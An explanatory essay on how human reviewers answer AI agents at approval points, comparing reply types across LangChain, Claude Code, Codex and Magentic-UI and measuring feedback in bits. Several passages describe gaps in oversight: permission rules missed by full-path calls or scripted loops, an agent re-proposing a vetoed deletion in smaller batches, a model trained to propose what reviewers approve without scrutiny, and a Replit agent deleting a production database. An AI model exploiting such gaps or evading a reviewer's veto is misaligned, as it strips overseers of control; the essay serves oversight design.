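# What a human reviewer can tell an AI agent at an approval point, and what the agent does with it

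## What is an approval point, and what can a reviewer reply?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can read files, run commands, send emails and change databases, and each step depends on the result of the last. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing the receipts from a business trip. Without a script written in advance, the agent transcribes each photo, submits the expenses one by one, and changes its plan if the system flags a hotel bill as too high.

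Many agents stop before taking an action that is hard to undo and wait for a person's reply. This pause is called an approval point, and the person is the reviewer. In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer can only say yes or no. Other arrangements let the reviewer change the action, set a rule, or tell the agent to take a different approach. The choice of arrangement matters because the reviewer often knows something about the action that the agent doesn't, and can share it in the reply if the arrangement allows.

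### How an agent acts

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and cannot run anything, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can, however, produce a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the command to run or the address to write to.

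The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and passes messages to and from it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model for its next step. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

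So the model can act on the database or the mailbox only by writing a request, which the harness may or may not carry out. A reviewer's reply can affect the model's next step only through what the harness adds to that running text or does to the outside world.

Engineers use "harness" and "scaffolding" inconsistently. Some call the software that runs the loop the harness and the instructions and tool descriptions the scaffolding, while others, as Hugging Face notes, call everything except the model the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines the harness by its function, which is to stand between the model's output and any action outside the model. One of the layers Liu distinguishes governs the conditions under which a proposed action may be carried out, and approval points belong to that layer.

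### One pause from start to finish

Suppose an online shop is running out of storage, and an employee tells an agent to free some. The agent finds that the table of customer orders is the largest in the database and proposes to delete every order older than two years. Its tool call names a database tool and has one argument, the command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-12-05'`. The shop will need the records of some of those orders because customers are disputing the charges, but the command contains nothing about disputes.

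The harness compares the call with a policy set up beforehand. *Human-in-the-loop*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit LangChain, describes how a developer can let the agent read data freely and stop it only when a database command would change something. That is why the harness let the agent check table sizes earlier but pauses at the deletion. It saves the state of the run, so the reviewer can answer in ten seconds or the next morning.

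The reviewer typically sees the tool's name, its arguments and perhaps a short description. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model writes the description of a shell command. "Remove stale records" would be a fair description of the deletion, but it would omit that some of the orders are under dispute. A reviewer who can read the command will see exactly what it does, including the cut-off date, but not the consequences. The reviewer needs to know the business well enough to know about the disputes and recognize them as a reason to keep those orders.

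Once the reviewer replies, the harness resumes the run. After a plain approval, it runs the command and adds the database's output, such as a count of deleted rows, to the running text. In LangChain's toolkit, the model receives only that result, with no sign that a person reviewed the action. After a refusal, the harness does not run the command. It replaces the result with a message that the user rejected the call, including the reason if there was one. In either case, the model produces its next step from the longer text.

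Agents can also ask their users questions, and LangChain has a separate type of reply for answering them. The model receives this reply as the successful output of a tool, so LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals. If a developer did, the orders would stay in place, but the model's text would show the deletion as done.

An approval point can cover a single tool call or a whole plan. In the Plan Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user reviews, edits and approves the plan before the agent carries out any of it. A reviewer can give much the same kinds of reply in both cases, but they are easier to tell apart when they concern a single action.

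### Six replies

The reviewer of the order deletion might approve it, and the command runs exactly as the agent wrote it.

The reviewer might instead approve the command and add "don't ask again". This is a standing permission, an approval that also covers future actions of the same kind. The rule the harness saves determines which actions count as the same kind. A rule for this exact command would be nearly useless, because next month's cut-off date will differ. A rule for any deletion from the orders table would spare the reviewer many interruptions, but it would also allow a command that deletes last week's orders.

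A veto is a bare refusal, with no reason and no alternative. The orders stay where they are and the storage problem remains.

An edit is a change that the reviewer makes to the proposed action before it runs. Here the reviewer could add `AND disputed = false` to the end of the command, if the table has a `disputed` column. The edited command would delete the old orders except the disputed ones.

A constraint is a rule that the reviewer states and intends to apply to later actions too, such as "never delete records under dispute". It blocks the current command and also applies when the agent later handles refunds, invoices and customer emails.

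In a redirection, the reviewer refuses the action and gives the agent a different one, such as "archive them instead". The agent then has to work out where the archive should go, what format it should have, and whether moving the orders there frees any storage.

Reviewers who can type freely will mix these kinds of reply. For example, "No, archive them, and never delete anything under dispute" is both a redirection and a constraint.

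### What the harness enforces and what the model interprets

The harness carries out some of these replies exactly as the reviewer gives them. An approval runs the command, a veto blocks it, an edit replaces it, and a standing permission adds an entry to a list that the harness checks from then on. This happens whether or not the model understands or cooperates, and even if the reviewer has judged badly, for example by making a careless edit.

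A constraint or a redirection is different because it is a written sentence. The harness can block the pending deletion and pass the sentence to the model, but what happens next depends on how the model interprets it and whether its next tool calls follow it. *Configure permissions*, part of Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, says that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas written instructions shape what the model attempts without changing what the harness allows.

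Wang, Li and Tian (2026) are harsher about written rules that only the model upholds. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, they write that relying on such rules is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". They are concerned with security, particularly prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The comparison is fair when an attacker can tell the model to ignore the rule. It applies less to ordinary work, where nobody is trying to subvert the agent and the open question is how reliably a model follows a rule it has been given.

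Enforcement also has a weakness, because software matches patterns and can miss what the reviewer meant by a rule. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let a download command reach only one website. The rule doesn't match the same command with an option placed before the address, or a short link on another site that redirects to the permitted one. Similarly, a rule that blocks commands beginning with `DELETE FROM orders` wouldn't stop a script that empties the table by other means. It would also block harmless deletions, since the text of the command doesn't show which orders are under dispute. Someone could enforce "never delete records under dispute" by writing a program that looks up every affected order before a deletion runs. A reviewer responding to a prompt can write that rule as a sentence, which covers cases that no pattern anticipates, but there is no guarantee that the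 model will apply it.

The harness can enforce a veto or an edit, but the model still decides what to do next. After a veto, the command does not run, and the model may still propose the same deletion in smaller batches. After an edit, the edited command runs, but the model may not learn of the change. LangChain's toolkit adds a note about it by default, while the one in Anthropic's guide returns the result without mentioning the edit. An agent that doesn't know about the edit could find the disputed orders still in the table and try to delete them again.

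Claude Code lets a reviewer attach a comment to a yes, but Anthropic explains that the harness runs the action before delivering the comment. A reviewer who chose "yes" and typed "but leave out the disputed ones" would have approved deleting all the orders, and the model would receive the comment only after they were gone.

### This action or later ones

Replies also differ in whether they apply to later actions. The harness applies a plain approval, a veto or an edit only to the action on the screen. A standing permission or a constraint covers actions that nobody has proposed yet. A redirection is closer to the first group because it replaces the current action with another, though a model might reasonably take "archive them instead" as a hint about how to handle the next old table too.

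| Reply | In the example | What carries it out | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Run the deletion as written | Harness | This action |
| Approve and don't ask again | Run it, and run matching deletions without asking | Harness | This action and later ones that fit the saved rule |
| Veto | Do not run it | Harness | This action |
| Edit | Run it without the disputed orders | Harness | This action |
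| Constraint | "Never delete records under dispute" | Model, once the harness has passed it on | This action and later ones |
| Redirection | "Archive them instead" | Harness blocks the deletion, model devises the archiving | This action and its replacement |

Two of the six replies in the table are meant to apply to future actions. The harness enforces the one that loosens control, while the model has to interpret the one that tightens it. The two can also last for different lengths of time. When a reviewer chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file, where it applies to later sessions in the same project. A constraint typed in reply to a prompt becomes part of the text of one session. Bolin describes how Codex replaces that text with a shorter version once it grows too long, and a constraint survives this only if the shorter version preserves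 it. A new session starts without the constraint unless someone has copied it into the agent's standing instructions or other lasting storage.

### Three questions about a reply

The first is what the agent can learn from the reply. A reviewer might veto the order deletion for many reasons: the cut-off date is too recent, the tax office wants the records, this is the wrong database, or the reviewer is in a hurry and refuses anything with "delete" in it. An edit that leaves the disputed orders out of the deletion rules out most of these reasons, and a constraint states the rule explicitly. The value of the extra options depends on how much more an agent can learn from the fuller replies and whether reviewers take the trouble to give them.

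If the reviewer rejects a deletion, the agent may have to change its plan mid-task because later steps relied on the space the deletion would have freed. It also has to judge how broadly the reviewer's correction applies. "Never delete records under dispute" should stop it from deleting emails about a disputed order, but not from clearing out temporary files.

A reviewer's reply changes the text that the model works from, but the model itself is the same after the session as before. Training does change the model. A developer collects records of past runs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that behaviour with high scores becomes more likely. Liu points out that stored runs can be used for this if the users have consented. If a developer counted approvals towards the score, the model might come to propose better actions, or it might come to propose whatever reviewers tend to approve with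 little scrutiny, under labels like "remove stale records". These would largely be the same actions if the reviewer checked every command against the facts, but they would differ to the extent that reviewers approved actions they would have refused on a closer look.

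## What do current agent products let a reviewer say?

Few agent products offer all six replies. Wang and colleagues surveyed the public documentation of 21 widely used agent systems up to April 2026 and found that 15 pause for a person's approval while the agent is running. The most common format is a yes or no that the harness can save for next time.

The survey sorts the approval formats into five classes. ChatGPT Actions, which lets ChatGPT call outside services, accepts a plain yes or no, as does Manus, a general-purpose agent, by default. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI also let the reviewer approve an action together with later ones like it. LangChain's toolkit lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has four tiers: allow, warn, require a further check, and deny. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, and Microsoft's Agent Framework let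 the reviewer attach comments or changes to an approval.

The count of 15 is more reliable than the sorting into categories. Claude Code is listed under "yes or no with a memory", but its manual also describes a comment field on both answers, which would put it in the same category as Devin. LangChain's rejections carry comments too. Cursor's tiers are set in an administrator's console, so they look more like outcomes someone assigns in advance than answers a reviewer picks.

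The simplest approval formats also tend to give the reviewer the least information. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Actions and Manus by default ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, while Devin shows a plan or a set of code changes. An edit button would be of little use if the reviewer couldn't see the command.

### LangChain's four decisions

LangChain publishes the text that the model receives after each reply, and one of its examples resembles the online shop. A user asks an agent to archive old orders and then delete them. The agent proposes three tool calls at once. One only reads data and runs immediately. The other two, which write an archive file and run a deletion with a cut-off date, wait for review. The developer has set the file tool to accept all four replies but the database tool to accept only approve and reject, so a reviewer could not edit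 the deletion to add `AND disputed = false`.

*Approve* runs the call as proposed, and the model gets only the tool's output.

*Edit* runs the call with the reviewer's arguments. The model's message still contains the original call, so the harness puts a note before the result. The note includes an explanation that a human reviewer replaced the call, the version that ran, and the words "This was intentional and authorized. Do not re-issue your original call." A developer can reword or remove the note.

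Even with the note available, LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. It gives no measurements, but the deletion example shows how this could happen. Leaving the disputed orders out of the deletion still frees some storage, so the agent's plan mostly still works. If the reviewer instead pointed the command at a different table, the result would no longer fit the agent's task, and the agent might well try again.

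A setting determines how much a reviewer can change by editing a call. In the default mode, which collects all pending calls into one request, the reviewer can switch to a different tool, so an edit could turn a deletion into an archiving job. The harness would carry out that redirection itself, and the model wouldn't have to interpret anything. In the newer mode, which pauses each call separately, the reviewer can't change the tool, and the harness ignores any argument that the tool doesn't declare.

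*Reject* skips the call and passes the reviewer's reason to the model. If the reviewer gives no reason, the harness sends a prewritten message that the tool did not run and that the model should not retry the same call unless the user asks. The developer or LangChain wrote this message, and the reviewer may never have seen it. For tools with side effects, LangChain recommends a more specific message that makes clear whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try something safer.

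*Respond* is mainly for answering the agent's questions, but reviewers can also use it to say they have already done the job by hand, which none of the six replies covers. In LangChain's example, the reviewer tells the agent that they have saved the archive file to a shared drive.

How reliably the harness enforces these decisions depends on the developer's setup. In the default mode, it matches replies to pending calls by their order in a list, so an application that swapped two replies could approve the deletion and reject the archive. A developer can also write a function to select which calls need review. The harness runs this function again after the reviewer answers, and if it now returns that no review is needed, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call.

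### Claude Code, Codex and Magentic-UI

A typical Claude Code prompt for a shell command shows a short description, the command and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. In auto mode, a classifier (an automatic checker) reviews later actions in the user's place. None of the options lets the user edit the command, but the user can add a comment to the plain yes or the no.

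When a reviewer refuses an action in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and the agent keeps working. If the reviewer adds no comment, the agent stops and waits for the user to say something, at least in the main conversation, according to Anthropic. In LangChain's toolkit, an agent refused without a comment keeps working and may look for another way to free the storage. Claude Code's options that save a rule don't accept comments, so a reviewer cannot answer "don't ask again, except for orders under dispute".

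Developers who build their own agents on Claude can offer reviewers more replies. Anthropic lists six: approve, approve with changes, approve and remember, reject, suggest an alternative, and redirect entirely. The developer's program returns only allow or deny. An allow can include changes or rules to remember. A rejection and a suggested alternative are both a deny with a message, and differ only in what the message contains. To redirect the agent entirely, the program sends it a new instruction outside the approval point.

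Codex asks for approval less often. By default it works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex can read files, make edits and run commands in its working folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It may therefore delete a file in the working folder by mistake without ever asking a reviewer.

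When Codex does ask, the reviewer has little room to explain. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes how an editor or another program shows the user Codex's requests and sends back the answers. In the April 2026 version, the user can accept a proposed command, accept it for the session, accept it and save a rule, decline it, or cancel. Declining lets the agent continue its turn, while cancelling also interrupts the turn. None of these answers lets the user edit the command or add free text. A user who wants the orders archived has to refuse the deletion and then type the request as an ordinary message.

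Users of Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, can give their fullest replies before the work begins. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that first writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite the steps or type a comment to get a new version, and nothing runs until the user accepts. In one example, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can correct the plan at once.

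A reviewer who edits a plan can be less certain of the result than one who edits a tool call. Magentic-UI's software goes through the accepted steps in order, but at each step a model writes the detailed instruction and judges whether the step is complete. The user's wording affects the outcome only through how that model interprets it.

For single actions, Magentic-UI asks the user only for a yes or no. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Actions labelled "always" trigger a prompt every time, and for those labelled "possibly", a second model decides whether to prompt the user. Mozannar and colleagues argue that clearing up a misunderstanding before a long run takes much less effort than correcting it afterwards, which is a good reason to work on the plan carefully. But some problems only show up in the action itself. For example, a step that reads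 "delete old orders" gives no cut-off date, and when the command later shows one, the prompt only lets the user approve or disapprove. Outside the prompt, the user can pause the run and type an instruction, or take over the agent's browser.

| Where the reviewer answers | Edit the proposal | Add text to a refusal | Give a standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's toolkit | Yes, if the developer allows it | Yes | No |
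| Anthropic's developer kit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, shell command | No | Yes | Yes, saved for the project |
| Codex, shell command | No | No | Yes, for the session or saved |
| Magentic-UI, plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magentic-UI, irreversible action | No | No | No |

### Two places to put a constraint

None of these prompts has a button for adding a constraint. A reviewer who wants a rule such as "never delete records under dispute" to outlast the session has to put it in a settings file that the harness checks or an instruction file that the model reads.

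OpenAI's *Rules* describes settings rules for Codex that match the opening words of a command and then allow it, prompt the user, or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. Whoever writes a rule can add examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these when it loads the file. The rule can also include a justification, which Codex may show when it blocks a command, and OpenAI suggests naming an alternative there. For example, a rule that forbids a deletion script could recommend the archiving script instead, so the rule would store a redirection as well as a constraint.

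Rule matching can miss commands, and this weakens bans more than permissions. Codex splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part. If a script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex treats the whole script as one unit, so a rule about `rm`, the command that deletes files, doesn't match an `rm` inside it. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for permissions, because an unmatched script isn't automatically allowed. But a ban on `rm` doesn't block the script, so only the sandbox and the general approval policy still apply.

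Claude Code checks for banned commands inside loops and nested commands, and Anthropic says its deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. But whether a rule matches still depends on how the model writes the command. A banned program can get through if the model calls it by its full path, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For stronger protection, it recommends the sandbox or a hook, a small program that inspects each call before it runs.

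A reviewer can put a sentence into an instruction file unchanged, but the product relies solely on the model to follow it. Claude Code's file is called `CLAUDE.md`, and Cursor has its own rules files. Wang and colleagues found written policies of some kind in 14 production systems, and they count five of these as having a policy layer of this type.

The paper concludes that ordinary users get the least reliable enforcement, because they write in plain language while developers write configuration that software can check. Its classification of policies only partly supports this. Two of the four kinds it attributes to end users, Claude Code's blocklist and Copilot CLI's permission flags, are settings that the harness enforces. The problem is narrower than the paper suggests. Users can enforce a rule about a tool's name or a command's wording, but a rule about disputes depends on facts that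 the command doesn't contain.

Wang and colleagues propose to close the gap by translating plain-language policies into enforceable ones. In results they cite, AgentSpec, a research system that uses a language model to generate rules, found about 71% of the necessary constraints. A user would have to notice the constraints it missed, which is harder than spotting a mistake in a written rule.

### Why standing permissions accumulate

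A reviewer who only answers prompts can expand the set of actions that the harness runs without asking, but can't shrink it within a session. A standing permission adds a class of actions to the set, while a plain approval, an edit or a veto leaves it unchanged. Claude Code's prompt, for example, has a "yes, and don't ask again" option but no option for a standing refusal.

Each addition can look harmless but allow more than the reviewer intended. Suppose the shop's agent needs to count the orders in the database using `psql`, a command-line program. If the reviewer saves a rule that allows any command starting with `psql`, the count runs without a prompt, but so does a later command that deletes the whole table.

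The permission may also apply beyond the project where the reviewer gave it. Claude Code's saved shell rules apply only within one project, whereas Codex saves them to a file in the user's home folder and loads them in every project. Codex may also suggest the rule's pattern, and OpenAI tells users to check the suggestion carefully before accepting it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that the new rule would allow.

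Claude Code's permission to edit files and Codex's "accept for session" both expire when the session ends. Saved permissions last until someone removes them or adds a stricter rule that overrides them. In Claude Code, `/permissions` lists every rule and the file it comes from. Removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task.

Wang and colleagues call the gradual widening "scope creep" and report that only two of the 21 systems, Cursor's administrator policy and the agent OpenClaw, support any narrowing. That count is too low, because their appendix also credits Claude Code with narrowing through its settings. They argue more convincingly that widening takes one keystroke at a prompt already on the screen, while narrowing requires users to remember that a rule exists and go look for it. They add that users rarely narrow a rule, but give no figures.

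As an example of accumulated permissions, they also cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. By their own account, the cause was a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. The incident shows the damage an overly broad permission can do, but it is weak evidence that permissions become broad through successive approvals.

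The broadest standing permission lets software do the reviewing. Users can turn this on in Claude Code by choosing "switch to auto mode" at a prompt, and in Codex through a setting that sends approval requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI says this agent may allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, requires sufficient user authorization for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. Because the person no longer answers each request, a fact that only they know, such as which customers are disputing a charge, can affect the decision only if it is already in the text the software reads.

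### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the category. These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in the Act's eight listed areas of use, and left the oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems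 have until August 2028. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a way to edit an action, explain a refusal or set a rule for later. A yes-or-no prompt with a stop button could plausibly meet the requirements on control, but a prompt that hides what the agent is about to do would be hard to reconcile with the requirements on understanding.

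## How much can an agent learn from each kind of reply?

A company can meet a legal duty with a yes-or-no prompt and still give its agent little information about why the reviewer said no. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can be used to measure how much the agent learns about the reason from the reply. The calculation needs a list of the possible replies and an estimate of how likely each one was under each possible reason.

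### Bits and the number of possible replies

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as how a fair coin landed. Two bits can pick out one of four equally likely possibilities, and three bits can pick out one of eight. A choice among n replies carries at most log₂(n) bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. Codex accepts five answers, so a reviewer's choice among them carries at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, and part of that concerns how long a permission lasts.

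An edit or a sentence comes from a far larger set of possible replies. Ten words, each drawn from a list of 1,000 common ones, can form 1,000¹⁰ different strings, which corresponds to about 100 bits. The useful content is much smaller, because most of those strings are nonsense and a reviewer could word the same wish in many ways, but it can still easily exceed one bit.

Yes-or-no replies can convey at most one bit each, averaged over many replies, and real reviewers convey less. If a reviewer approves 95% of what the agent proposes, the replies average at most 0.29 bits, because the agent could have guessed most of them. Mistakes also reduce how much the agent can learn. A reviewer who randomly presses the wrong button one time in twenty can convey at most 0.71 bits per reply, a maximum that engineers call the channel's capacity.

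### A reply as a choice among options

Roboticists studied how to interpret such replies before today's agents existed. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that one formula covers many kinds of human feedback, from pressing an off switch to giving an instruction in words. They start from a reward function, which scores every trajectory, or whole course of action from start to finish, by how much the person wants it. The person knows roughly what they want, and the robot has to infer it from what they do.

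The robot needs two things to interpret a piece of feedback. One is the choice set, which contains everything the person could have done. The other is a grounding function, written ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory or a mixture of trajectories. The translation is necessary because the reward function applies only to trajectories. For example, ψ translates "avoid the rug" into paths that go around the rug, which the reward function can score.

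Jeon and colleagues then assume that people choose better options more often, though not always. They use a formula known as the Boltzmann distribution:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The left side is the probability that the person chooses option c if their reward function is r. The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the best.

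Bayes' rule turns this into a way of learning:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the probability the robot gave to reward function r before the reply, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. A reward function gains probability if the reply was more likely under it than under the others on average.

The simplest case is the off switch. The person can press it or do nothing. Doing nothing leads to the trajectory the robot had planned, and pressing the switch leads to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still:

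P(off | r) = exp(β · r(stopped)) / (exp(β · r(stopped)) + exp(β · r(planned)))

When a person stops a robot, the robot learns that they prefer it standing still to carrying out its plan, but not what they would prefer to both. A veto is similar, but the agent may carry on with the rest of the task, so it learns that the person prefers the task without that action to the task with it.

For a correction, Jeon and colleagues consider a person who pushes a robot's arm. The choice set contains every push the person could have given. The grounding takes the actual push, d, and spreads it smoothly along the rest of the planned path, using a matrix written A⁻¹:

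P(d | r) = exp(β · r(planned + A⁻¹d)) / Σ exp(β · r(planned + A⁻¹d′))

An edit to a tool call is easier to interpret than a physical push on a robot, because the edited command runs exactly as written. The agent doesn't have to guess how to smooth the correction into a movement.

For language, the grounding maps a sentence s to G(s), the set of all trajectories consistent with it, and treats each of them as equally likely:

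P(s | r) = exp(β · mean reward over G(s)) / Σ exp(β · mean reward over G(s′))

A robot told "Do not go into the water" can conclude that it should still move. Staying still would also obey the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The formula accounts for this through the sum in its denominator, which compares the sentence with others the person could have used. An agent that reasoned this way about "never delete records under dispute" would conclude that it may go on deleting other old records.

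The formulas describe what an ideal reasoner with the right assumptions could learn from a reply. A language model doesn't explicitly calculate any of this when it reads one, and a real agent may learn less.

### The order deletion in numbers

Suppose the online shop's agent has proposed to delete every order older than two years. It considers four hypotheses:

- The command is fine.
- The reviewer wants to spare the disputed orders.
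- The reviewer wants the orders archived and not deleted.
- This is the wrong time of day, perhaps because a large deletion would slow the shop down.

If the four are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25, and the agent's uncertainty is log₂(4), or 2 bits. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

Say the reviewer vetoes a good command 5% of the time and one they object to 95% of the time. In the Boltzmann formula for two options, this means that β times the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. The overall probability of a veto is:

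0.25 × (0.05 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95) = 0.725

After a veto, the probability that the command was fine falls to 0.25 × 0.05 / 0.725, or about 0.017. Each of the other hypotheses rises to 0.25 × 0.95 / 0.725, or about 0.328. To find the remaining uncertainty, multiply each probability p by log₂(1/p) and add up the results:

0.017 × 5.86 + 3 × (0.328 × 1.61) ≈ 0.10 + 1.58 = 1.68 bits

The veto therefore gives the agent 2 − 1.68, or about 0.32 bits. The agent can be almost certain that something is wrong, but it cannot tell which of the three objections the reviewer has.

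Now suppose the reviewer adds `AND disputed = false` to the command. There are so many possible edits that this exact one is improbable under any hypothesis, but Bayes' rule depends only on the relative sizes. Let the likelihoods be in the ratio 0.02 : 0.90 : 0.04 : 0.04. The hypotheses started out equal and these four numbers add up to one, so they are also the new probabilities. The remaining uncertainty is:

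0.02 × 5.64 + 0.90 × 0.15 + 2 × (0.04 × 4.64) ≈ 0.11 + 0.14 + 0.37 = 0.62 bits

The agent learns about 1.38 bits from the edit, more than four times as much as from the veto. The same method can measure how much it learns from an approval.

| Reply | Command is fine | Spare disputed orders | Archive only | Wrong time of day | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 bits |
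| Veto | 0.017 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.32 bits |
| Approve | 0.864 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.21 bits |
| Edit that spares disputed orders | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.38 bits |

The approval carries more than one bit of information because the agent had given it a probability of only 0.275. The yes-or-no prompt yields an average of 0.275 × 1.21 + 0.725 × 0.32, or about 0.56 bits, which is within the limit. An agent whose proposals were nearly always good would learn almost nothing from an approval and more from a veto, which would be unexpected.

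An agent learns little by repeating a proposal. However many times the reviewer vetoed the same deletion, the agent could at best rule out "the command is fine". Three equally likely hypotheses would remain, with an uncertainty of log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, so the vetoes could yield at most 0.42 bits in total. To learn more from a yes or no, the agent has to change its proposal. If it proposed archiving next, it would learn a good deal from an approval, but the reviewer would have to answer another prompt.

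The agent can't learn much more about these four hypotheses from the constraint "never delete records under dispute" than from the edit, since there were only 2 bits to learn. But the constraint can also help the agent learn whether the reviewer wants disputed records kept everywhere or only in this deletion, which the hypotheses don't cover. If the agent thought the two equally likely, it could gain up to one more bit from an answer. It learns little about this from the edit, because a reviewer with either wish would have made it.

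### What many replies add up to

An agent may receive dozens of replies from the same reviewer. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of feedback by how many reward functions remain possible after a given number of replies. The paper uses small grids in which a simulated agent moves from cell to cell. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the kinds of cell the agent passes through, and that the teacher never makes a mistake. Each reply then means that one trajectory scores at least as high as another, which rules out some of the possible weights. The remaining ambiguity is measured by the volume of the set of weights that are still possible.

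The four kinds of feedback correspond only loosely to replies at an approval point. An emergency stop, like a veto, means that halting was better than going on. A correction, like an edit, replaces the agent's trajectory with a better one from the same starting point. In a demonstration, the teacher carries out the task while the agent watches. LangChain's "respond" reply is a weak version of this, since the agent learns that the reviewer has done the job but may not learn how. In a comparison, the teacher picks the better of two trajectories. None of the approval prompts described earlier is designed for this, though an agent could show two versions of a command and ask which the reviewer prefers.

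With five queries of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration rules out more because it contrasts the best action with every alternative at each step, while each of the other replies rules out only one ordering. The ranking stayed the same when Larian and colleagues varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples at each setting. A single demonstration left only a small fraction of the possible weights, though comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier because later ones mostly ruled out what earlier ones had already excluded, just as an agent eventually learns nothing new from repeated vetoes of the same deletion.

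With unlimited data, the order changes, and comparisons leave the fewest possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A teacher who can compare any two trajectories can eventually rank all of them, including the bad ones. Demonstrations show only that the best trajectories beat the rest, not which of two poor ones is worse. A stop compares a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave fewer reward functions than each of the other three, except in special environments where different kinds of feedback give the same information. The order of the other three is less certain because it rests on calculations for one grid layout.

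Where a stop happens can matter as much as the kind of reply. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, randomly chosen stops taught the agent more than randomly chosen comparisons did. The stops mostly came just before the agent would have entered the lava, which had by far the largest effect on the reward. The two trajectories in a random comparison rarely differed in whether they touched lava. An approval point can have the same advantage if the developer sets the harness to pause at deletions and payments, where a refusal is most likely to concern something important.

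Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. If the differences that matter to the person never come up there, the replies will all fit several reward functions that differ elsewhere. An agent that worked only on tables without disputed orders could collect a year of vetoes and edits and still not know what to do with a dispute. Their study doesn't cover feedback in words, but a reviewer can mention disputes before any come up.

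These rankings count a demonstration and a stop as one query each, although a demonstration takes the teacher far longer. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot should choose which kind of feedback to ask for by its expected information gain, and note that the calculation can include the burden on the person. The expected gain is the average of log₂(P(c | r) / P(c)) over the possible reward functions r and replies c, where P(c) is the probability the robot assigns to a reply before it knows the reward function. For the yes-or-no prompt in the order example, the expected gain is the 0.56 bits calculated above. Jeon and colleagues also ran a related experiment in eight grids, in which the robot asked for whichever kind of feedback would narrow the possible reward functions most. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for settling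 the details. This fits what Larian and colleagues found six years later.

### When the agent is wrong about the reviewer's options

All of these calculations depend on the choice set, because a reply means something different if the reviewer had other ways to respond. In Jeon and colleagues' extended formula, the person first picks a kind of feedback, such as switching the robot off or correcting it, and then picks a reply of that kind. In one simulated grid, every available correction would have taken the robot through lava, so the person switched it off. A robot that considered why the person hadn't used a correction became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that considered only the off switch.

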